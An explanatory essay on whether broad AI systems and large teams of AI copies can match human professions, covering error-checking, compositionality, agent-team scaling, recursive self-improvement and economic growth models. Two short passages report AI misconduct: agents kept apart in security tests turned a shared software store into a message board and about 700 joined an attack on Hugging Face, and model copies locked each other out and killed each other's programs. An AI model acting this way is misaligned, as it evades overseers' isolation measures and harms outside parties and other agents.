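The twenty-step example assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. In a second version, the model checks its work after each step and, if it notices a mistake, retries that step once with the same 95% chance of success.

| Mistakes it notices and retries | Projects completed, 20 steps | Projects completed, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 44% | 1.6% |
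| 50% | 59% | 7% |
| 80% | 79% | 30% |
| All | 95% | 78% |

On long projects, the ability to notice mistakes can matter more than any of the specialised skills the project requires. This ability is useful in every field, so improving it could make a broad system much better at tasks that combine several fields, without adding to its knowledge of any of them.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small, cheap model to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs that takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. At every move, they asked the model the same question repeatedly until one answer led by a set number of votes, and it completed the puzzle without a mistake. This method works when each step is tiny and has one right answer, and when the model's mistakes are mostly random. If a model misunderstands something,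 it may give the same wrong answer every time.

AI agents do much worse at open-ended research. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then reviewed the results. The agents' work scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They also had AI tools review their drafts. These reviews pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

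An agent therefore has to both notice a mistake and go back and do something different. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day, and neither spent half of its budget. There were only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the new versions, and they may have preferred their own approach.

### Comparing the whole with its parts

Outside small puzzles, few studies seem to compare how well a model does on a combined task with what its separate skills would predict. Ofir Press and colleagues did so in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They asked versions of GPT-3 questions that combined two facts, such as who won a golf tournament in the year a certain singer was born, and also asked for each fact separately. Even when a model got both facts right, it got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time, and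 this error rate was no lower for larger models. It fell when the model wrote out and answered the intermediate questions. These models are now old, and the *Skill-Mix* experiments suggest that later ones combine skills much better, but the method is still useful.

Tests of complete projects usually don't measure how well the AI does each part separately. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) note that models can already write research software, create datasets and improve a well-defined score. But when agents had to invent a training method to match one that researchers had recently published, their best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's gains. Nobody tested the agents on each part of that project, so it is unclear whether they were unable to combine their skills or lacked another skill, such as having good ideas.

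OpenAI reported that between August and October its agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the odds of success at the others, the agents would complete roughly 17% of such projects (0.69 × 0.58 × 0.43).

A proper experiment would use a few hundred projects that each need, for example, biology, logistics and economics. The system would first attempt each part separately, with correct answers to the parts before it, and then attempt the whole project from a fresh start. The predicted success rate on whole projects would be the share of projects for which the system got every part right separately, which allows for some projects being easier than others. To test for super-additivity, three matched specialist systems would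 also attempt the projects, first pooling their work and then integrating it. Equally long projects in biology alone would show how much of any failure is due to length.

If the system is expected to complete 73% of the projects but completes only 50%, about 30 projects would usually be enough to detect the shortfall. Detecting a surplus would take more projects, about 300 to distinguish 80% from 73%. At the Remote Labor Index's average price of $633 per project, professionals could produce reference answers for 300 projects for about $190,000. According to TechRadar's figures, one of OpenAI's heavier users of coding agents spends that much in a little over eight days.

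## Can many copies of one system do the work of whole professions?

A system that completed all 300 of those projects as well as the professionals did would have matched the experts one at a time. But a profession is thousands of people working at once, who divide up problems, read each other's results and find each other's mistakes.

For some work this makes little difference. If one copy of a model can prepare a tax return as well as an accountant, ten thousand copies can prepare ten thousand returns without exchanging information. OpenAI's October batch of mathematics was mostly like this, since twice the computing would have allowed about twice as many attempts.

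By contrast, ten thousand copies designing one aircraft could duplicate each other's work, wait for each other's results, or produce wings that don't fit the fuselage.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms a superintelligence could take. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that the whole far outperforms anything that exists now. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way people are smarter than chimpanzees.

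Greater speed, greater numbers and greater ability help with different problems. A calculation that would take one physicist 1,000 days would take a mind running 1,000 times faster one day, even if every step depended on the one before. A thousand ordinary physicists could finish it in a day only if they could split it into a thousand separate parts. If half of the steps had to follow one another, they would need just over 500 days. And if the calculation depended on an idea that no ordinary physicist could have, neither speed nor numbers would help.

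Amodei's country of geniuses has all three advantages, so it could be extremely powerful even if the copies worked together badly.

### What copies can tell each other

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that copies of a network can share knowledge in a way people can't. A network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights. If a thousand copies each study different material, a computer can average the changes to their weights and give every copy the result, so each one learns from what they all studied. No two brains are wired the same way, so people have to share what they know in sentences. Hinton reckons a sentence carries about a hundred bits of information, while a large network has many billions of weights.

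Developers train large models in much this way, which helps explain how one model can know so much. But today's agents normally don't update their weights while they work. Two copies start with the same knowledge, and if one later discovers something, it has to write it down for the other, as a person would.

A copy can hand over every file and note it has made, but the recipient can read only a limited amount at once. Ord gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol, which can process a million tokens (pieces of words) at a time. If ten copies have each reasoned for 900,000 tokens, none of them can read all the others' reasoning, so they have to exchange summaries. A single agent that reasons for many millions of tokens also has to keep summarising its own earlier work. Ord thinks adding agents might become competitive with longer reasoning at such lengths.

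### Competence and mosaic intelligence

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, presents an economic model of how such teams might perform. Legg also co-authored the universal intelligence formula.

In their main example, every worker has a level of skill at coding, another at writing, and a separate ability to coordinate with colleagues. A team's *competence*, *L*, is the harmonic mean of its average skills:

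*L* = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

When competence is measured as the harmonic mean of two skills, a coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer who scores 1 for coding and 9 for writing. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5, even though no member has improved. The team scores higher because the harmonic mean depends heavily on the weaker skill, and each specialist makes up for the other's weakness.

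Imas and colleagues call this advantage *mosaic intelligence*. It is a form of integration, but in their model people also have different weaknesses, while copies of one AI share the same ones. Suppose an AI scores 9 at coding and 3 at writing (figures chosen for illustration). It equals the best human coder, and its overall competence of 4.5 is two and a half times that of either specialist alone. But any number of copies still averages 9 and 3, so their competence stays at 4.5, below the mixed human team's 5. A team that is half copies and half human writers averages 5 and 6, which gives it a competence of about 5.5, higher than either of the other teams.

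The result depends on the harmonic mean, which assumes that all the work needs both skills. On pure coding jobs, the copies would easily outperform the mixed group. A developer could also improve the model's writing, and once it scored above 5 on both skills, no mixture of these coders and writers would have higher competence than the copies.

### Coordination and the size of a team

*Coordination*, written *y*\*, determines what happens as a team grows. In the example, a team of *m* workers produces this much per worker:

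*L* × *e*^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y*\* − 1)

The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work. It grows quickly in a small team and then levels off, at a height set by φ (phi), which is 7/4 here. The last term sets the help that colleagues give each other against the attention they cost each other. If *y*\* is below 1, the cost eventually outweighs everything else, and output per worker peaks and then falls. The peak comes at:

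best team size = φ ÷ (1 − *y*\*) − 1

The coders and writers have a *y*\* of 0.75, so their best team size is 1.75 ÷ 0.25 − 1 = 6. With a *y*\* of 0.97 it would be about 57, and with 0.99 it would be 174. Only if *y*\* exceeds 1 does output per worker rise without limit. For an AI with a competence of 5, the formula gives these outputs per copy:

| Coordination (*y*\*) | 1 copy | 6 copies | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
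|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 18 | 18 | 11 |
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 28 | 29 |
| 1.1 | 13 | 27 | 45 | 72 |

Doubling the AI's competence would double every number in the table but leave the best team size unchanged. With a *y*\* of 0.75, 10,000 copies would produce about 29,000 in total as a single team and about 138,000 in separate teams of six.

In the model, tests of individuals can also mislead. Imas and colleagues add two coordinators, who score 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination. Any test of individual skill would rank them last. Yet when one of them joins six specialists, the team's output rises from about 83 to 91, an increase of more than three times what she could produce alone.

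Imas and colleagues don't present this as a forecast. They call the formula a little ad hoc, and they expect regulation, competition and limited capacity to prevent a single giant AI firm even if *y*\* passed 1. *y*\* would pass 1 only if each new copy helped the others more than it distracted them, however many there already were. They think this is possible because copies share the same weights, can pass on their work in full and can pursue the same objective, but they regard it as a question for experiments.

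### How well do agents work together?

In early experiments cited by Imas and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that systems of several agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because agents misunderstood each other, lost information in handovers or didn't check results properly. An agent working alone might also have failed, so these rates don't show whether the extra agents made performance worse.

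Kim and colleagues (2025) compared teams of AI agents with single agents. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, the teams performed 39% to 70% worse. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, which summarises the work, also reports very large gains on tasks that agents can do in parallel. Both results fit the example of the thousand physicists.

Comparisons like these can favour teams unfairly, because several agents usually do more computing than one. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens. They tested three families of models and five ways of organising a team on questions that require combining several facts. According to the website Tandemly, the single agent did at least as well as every kind of team once the number of tokens was reasonably large.

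Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct test of integration. Four copies of a model had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each copy also knew something the others didn't, and these private facts favoured the better one. A single copy with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36% of the time.

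Most groups failed to use what their members knew, even though there were only four copies, with identical weights and the same goal. People often make the same mistake by talking about what everybody already knows. Mythos 5's much higher score suggests the weakness isn't permanent, although even its groups did worse than one copy with all the facts.

### More agents or longer reasoning?

A developer with more computing power can run more agents or let one agent reason for longer. Toby Ord compared the two in *Swarm Scaling* (2026). According to Imas and colleagues, he found that adding agents brought roughly half the gain of longer reasoning. Economists use a parameter λ (lambda) to describe the loss when workers duplicate or delay each other's work. *N* workers sharing a problem get as much done as *N*^λ workers would without that loss.

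Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. He notes that this is very close to economists' estimates for human teams.

| Copies sharing a problem | Equivalent number if λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.7 | If λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 630 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 1,000,000 |

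The last row is an extrapolation far beyond any experiment. If it held, a million copies working on one problem would do about as much as an institution between a large research institute and a large university in size. On a million separate problems, they would still do a million times the work of one copy.

Some forecasts of AI progress assume much better returns from adding researchers. Naam points out in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that in a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling the research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. With Ord's λ, doubling the number of agents would multiply their effective labour by only 1.4 to 1.6. But Ord measured one generation of models, and λ may well be different for AI research, where agents can run many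 experiments in parallel.

In the largest publicised team so far, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gave most of the credit to the underlying model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said. He said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but the experiment was too expensive to repeat.

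That was an expert's impression rather than a measurement, and the agents may still have saved a lot of time. Together they worked for 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. If Ord's λ applied to them, they did in 88 hours what would have taken one agent one to six years. Brown could be right that a single agent would eventually have reached the same result, but OpenAI might not have been willing to wait that long.

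Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest that adding agents mainly speeds up the work. Understanding AI reports that the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Naam concludes that extra agents help much more with solving problems sooner than with solving harder ones. The distinction may not matter much, though, to someone facing a deadline or a rival.

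### Large teams that divided the work

Other results from 2026 are more favourable to teams. Anthropic had 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview look for security flaws in 15 software projects, with a shared forum to coordinate and review each other's findings. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise in different kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working independently.

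The comparison favours the team, which used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, while Anthropic had assigned the independent agents to the core of each project. About half of the team's discoveries were outside the core, and within it the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. However, only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so even within the core the team was finding different flaws.

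When agents look for flaws, one that misses a flaw doesn't hold up the others. Anthropic also asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together in 12 hours. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of the agents' work that made it into the game fell as the teams grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its work accepted. All the games were bad, even Sonnet 5's, which suggests that the agents also lacked taste.

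In September, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley found that teams of agents outscored single agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and computing power. Only the team could finish one of the tasks. According to Understanding AI, teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. This is probably the best evidence that a team can do things a single agent can't, but it comes from only a few examples.

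How a developer organises the agents seems to matter too. Cursor, which makes programming tools, had a swarm of agents build a web browser from scratch, but the result fell far short of polished software. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how the company then redesigned the swarm and had it rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation alone. *Cursor Agent Swarms* attributes the improvement to separating planning from execution, since the old swarm had used more agents, cost more and produced a worse result.

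People may not have to design such arrangements for much longer. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick admits he was wrong to expect agents to need careful human management. He now thinks AI can learn to organise work too.

Agents can also organise themselves for purposes that nobody gave them. During security tests in July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had tried to keep apart found a shared store of software and used it as a message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Understanding AI describes how they formed teams and divided up the work. Imas and colleagues treat the episode as a breakdown, because the agents shared false beliefs about how the test would be marked and neglected their assigned tasks. The agents seem to have been much better at dividing up the work than at questioning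 whether they should do it.

A large team can also achieve a lot without coordinating well. Suppose 1,000 agents each search a different part of a DNA database for 20 hours. Together they do 20,000 hours of searching, about ten years of full-time work for one person, and none of them needs to know what the others have found. If one agent discovered a new enzyme, that would be better evidence that a large amount of searching gets results than that the agents coordinate well.

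### Copies with the same habits

Members of a profession also differ in where they trained and which methods they favour, so some pursue ideas that others would dismiss. In Hong and Page's simulation, a group of the best problem solvers did worse than a more diverse group because its members all got stuck in the same places. Copies of one model could be an extreme case of this.

Anthropic found several examples of agents behaving alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In another experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity all flooded the system with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests,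 and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in ordinary use, where they will have different backgrounds and come from different companies.

Copies don't necessarily pursue the same objective either. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program into three programming languages, without telling them about each other. The copies assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking each other out and killing each other's programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or not at all. Accountants and lawyers often work for clients with opposing interests, and copies that replaced them would too.

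A developer could make a team more varied by building it from different models. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes "societies" of small specialist models in place of one giant one. Given a question about a new drug, for example, a coordinating model would send the legal parts to one specialist and the biochemical parts to another. This would be mosaic intelligence made entirely of machines, but so far it is mostly a proposal.

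Using different models doesn't guarantee useful variety. In the physics test, five agents built on models from five companies would together have solved no more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

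## Does broad capability compound, or do the weakest parts hold it back?

Ten thousand agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem produce a solution, but if they spent the same 88 hours on AI research, they might produce a better agent, and the next ten thousand would start out more capable. Most claims of exponential growth in AI depend on this possibility. The main objection, from economics, is that a process with many necessary steps can't go much faster than its slowest steps allow.

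### Machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument that capability compounds in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

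The argument depends only on the skill of designing machines, so breadth matters to it mainly because AI research requires mathematics, programming, a sense of which experiments are worth running, and the ability to notice when a result is wrong.

### Combining ideas

The economist Martin Weitzman gave breadth a more direct role in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, so each new idea can be paired with every existing one. *n* ideas form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas form 4,950. A system that knew every field could consider pairs that no specialist would think of.

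Suppose one pair in a hundred yields a useful new idea (an invented figure). In one version, researchers test every new pair each round. In the other, they have time to test only 5,000.

| Round | Ideas if they test every pair | Ideas if they test 5,000 pairs per round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 212 | 200 |
| 3 | 324 | 250 |
| 4 | 624 | 300 |
| 5 | 2,044 | 350 |

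In the middle column, the growth rate soon starts to rise, so the number of ideas eventually outgrows any exponential. In the last column, the number grows linearly, even though each round has more untested pairs than the one before. Weitzman likewise concluded from his own model that growth in the long run depends on how many ideas people have the resources to develop, because they will never run out of combinations to try.

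Larger combinations make the contrast more extreme. A hundred ideas have 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, and a machine that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. A system's success therefore depends on how few resources it needs to test a combination and how well it can guess which ones to skip. In medicine, a single test may mean giving a drug to thousands of people.

### When does growth accelerate?

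Economists describe the production of ideas with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

new ideas per year = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the amount of research labour, and λ is the same allowance for duplicated work that Ord estimated for teams of agents. *A* is the stock of ideas. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues measure it by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. By one measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. β determines how much harder it gets to improve *A* by a given percentage as *A* grows.

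Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows. If β is 0.6 and λ is 1, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers each time *A* grows tenfold to keep the same percentage growth. If λ is 0.5, it needs 16 times as many.

AI adds a loop to this picture, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Growth speeds up by itself, with no additional people or computing, if:

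(effect of ideas on new ideas) + (effect of ideas on capability) × (effect of capability on new ideas) > 1

With a β of 0.6, the first term is 0.4. The table shows how the growth rate has changed once algorithms are about a thousand times better (ten doublings), if the elasticities stay constant.

| Total elasticity | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (AI gives no help) | 1/64 of what it was |
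| 0.9 | Half |
| 1 | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | Double |

At 0.9, AI contributes more to the total than people's accumulated ideas do, and progress still slows down. So evidence that AI helps to build better AI doesn't show that progress will speed up. Growth is exponential only at exactly 1, and faster than exponential above that.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that growth would keep accelerating on its own if each additional point on Epoch AI's general index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports from engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become four times as productive at 15% per point, but only 2.4 times as productive at 9%. They call the estimate rough and say the 9% seems to be rising.

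Gains in AI capability might be narrow rather than broad. AI systems might get very good at optimising the benchmarks that AI researchers use, and so improve their own algorithms quickly, without getting much better at law or logistics. Compounding in AI research would then be weak evidence that one system could match every profession.

### Are ideas getting harder to find too quickly?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find, that research runs into bottlenecks, and that huge increases in computing power have usually produced much smaller increases in performance. For example, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it took 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density as it had in the early 1970s.

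The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, made a related objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. But although the number of scientists has grown exponentially, in his judgement progress has been roughly linear. He also thinks that a mind's abilities depend heavily on its surroundings, so improving the mind alone would soon stop helping.

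This is strong evidence that β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates, for industries from agriculture to semiconductors, that put the effect of ideas on new ideas well below 1. But throughout that history the researchers were people, whose numbers depended on births, schools and budgets. A better microscope doesn't produce more biologists. If a better AI model amounts to a larger research staff, *L* grows with *A*, and the history of science has no close equivalent to that feedback.

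### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from Epoch AI, at which the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached the highest level, full autonomy, in any work that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models did the rating.

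If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be greater, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR very tentatively attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI and would not rule out an overall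 speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Taking 80% of the gain gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, or 1.2 to 2.6 times across METR's wider range. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in real work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but the two figures could both be right. If AI made researchers 12 times as fast at 45% of their work and had no effect on the rest, they would finish all of their work 1.7 times as fast.

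### Can AI choose what to research?

If AI takes over the coding and the analysis, the choice of what to try next becomes more important. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of that choice at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026.

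Choosing a research project is harder to score. Anthropic's TASTE test has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labelled with the one that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with those labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its low score may partly reflect a difference of opinion, since even experts often disagree about such proposals.

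### Forecasts that have moved a long way

METR's report led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its timelines sharply. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would prefer having only AI researchers to having a team of the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will also be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

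Several of the forecasters' methods only extend a recent trend. If the trend in AI's research judgement continues in a straight line, it reaches the required level in the second half of 2027, while the trend in employees' own reports of their productivity reaches it in mid-2028. The forecasters' full model includes the feedback from AI to AI research. When they kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up today, the model's median date was February 2027.

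The same group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. It published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. By the end of that year, its revised model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved one milestone, the automation of coding, more than a year earlier. The group's August update changed little, and the large revision came three months later.

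Even with the most aggressive forecaster's assumptions, the August model gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR estimated. Either progress was much faster than a careful model predicted or METR's estimate is too high, and its range is wide enough for both. The forecasts for 2027 therefore depend a good deal on one uncertain estimate.

### The O-ring model

In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, whose thousands of other parts had worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a model after the seal in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of each task multiplied by the quality of all the others, so doing nine tasks very well can't make up for failing at the tenth.

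Kremer multiplied in the same way as Shockley did in his account of scientific papers, but was interested in how multiplication affects the value of an improvement. Suppose nine workers each get their task right 99% of the time. Replacing a tenth worker who succeeds 80% of the time with one who succeeds 99% of the time raises the team's success rate by 17 percentage points. If the other nine succeed only 80% of the time, the same replacement adds less than three points. Good workers are therefore worth most alongside other good workers, which is how Kremer explained why they tend to end up in the same firms and countries.

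For AI, this means that weak links hold a system back, and that fixing the last of them is very valuable. If a model is excellent at nine out of ten tasks, its developer gains far more from fixing the tenth than if the model were mediocre at all ten.

### What would unlimited software be worth?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the weak-link idea to the whole economy. They combine the output of all tasks with this formula:

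*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

*Y* is total output and *Yᵢ* is the output of each task. The formula leaves out the weights that make some tasks more important than others, and belongs to the same family as the generalised means that Fourati applied to test scores. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and when it is below 1, every task is essential.

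At σ = ½ the formula works like adding up hours. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which two are programming. Software that did the programming instantly would leave 98 hours, so the same people could complete about 2% more projects. If half of the hours became instant, they could complete twice as many, and if 99 of them did, a hundred times as many. In general, unlimited output of tasks that account for a share *s* of costs multiplies total output by 1/(1 − *s*). For any σ below 1, the multiplier is:

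(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti mostly use σ = 0.3, which makes tasks even harder to substitute for one another. They base this on studies of how easily machines replace labour and on trends in computer spending. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet computers' share of income in American business has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. We would expect this if extra computing soon runs into limits elsewhere.

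| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.3) | Output multiplied by (σ = ½) | σ = ½, if all freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7 | 100 | 10,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer at σ = ½. Even unlimited amounts of all the thinking people are now paid to do would raise output by half at the same σ, or by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3.

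The last column shows the gain in a case that the formula leaves out. Jones and Tonetti's multiplier holds everything else fixed, so programmers whose work becomes free don't move to other tasks. If they and their equipment could all move to the remaining tasks and be as productive there, the gain at σ = ½ would be 1/(1 − *s*)². Retraining takes time, and a programmer may make a poor electrician, so the true gain is probably between the two. The difference is trivial for software alone but enormous when AI can do nearly everything.

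In every column, the gains look small until coverage is almost complete and then rise steeply. At σ = ½, making the first 98% of tasks unlimited multiplies output by 50, and adding the next 1% raises that multiple to 100. Economists who see little effect in today's statistics and AI developers who expect an enormous one could therefore both be right about different stages of the same process. Slow growth so far is also weak evidence about what will happen when the last tasks are covered.

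### Jones and Tonetti's simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation speeds itself up, because removing tasks once and for all doesn't show how quickly automation might spread. Ideas make machines more productive, firms switch to machines for tasks that machines can do more cheaply than people, output grows, and part of the extra output pays for more research. But new ideas get harder to find as ideas accumulate.

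The model is calibrated to American data since 1950. Machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. But most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks. If firms had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated by 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

In one simulation, AI continues this pattern. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060. (An infinite income means that the model has stopped describing anything real, but growth would be extraordinary well before that.)

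Whether growth eventually explodes depends on whether people can automate every task. If 3% of tasks will always need human labour, growth in both simulations falls in the end to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. In the slower simulation, growth rates under the two outcomes would be almost identical for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell during that time which was coming.

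The results are sensitive to the inputs. About a month later, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) presented another version of the faster simulation, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 instead of 9.6%. The historical share of automated tasks is an estimate by ChatGPT, and Jones and Tonetti call it a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation were half as high, the lower bound on machines' yearly advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

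### Is the past a good guide?

Dominic Coey replied to an earlier version in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). He argued that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where it would be most profitable. Kremer's arithmetic supports him, since the more a weak link holds back, the more fixing it is worth.

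Coey also points out that the model has no feedback loop specific to AI. A better algorithm helps research only by making the whole economy richer, which allows more spending on research of every kind. In the loop that Cunningham and colleagues study, the algorithm is used directly in AI research. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies invest in them, and he doubts that the parameters for how hard ideas are to find would stay the same once AI did much of the searching.

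He admits that his objections don't show how large the effect would be, because nobody has put them all into a calibrated model. But they do show that growth in the simulations is slow partly because of an assumption about what AI is like.

Generality might matter even more. A combine harvester automated several tasks on a farm but none in an office, so automation spread gradually from one part of the economy to another. Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, a rate at which automating half of them takes about 40 years. A general system might learn hundreds of tasks at once. If that raised the rate to 20% a year, automating half would take about three years.

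Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still do for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. All three are partly physical, so how long people keep doing them depends largely on robots. If general-purpose robots could do the work of a typical person by about 2030, the slow improvement of human labour would no longer limit progress, and the remaining weak links might be constraints such as energy supply.

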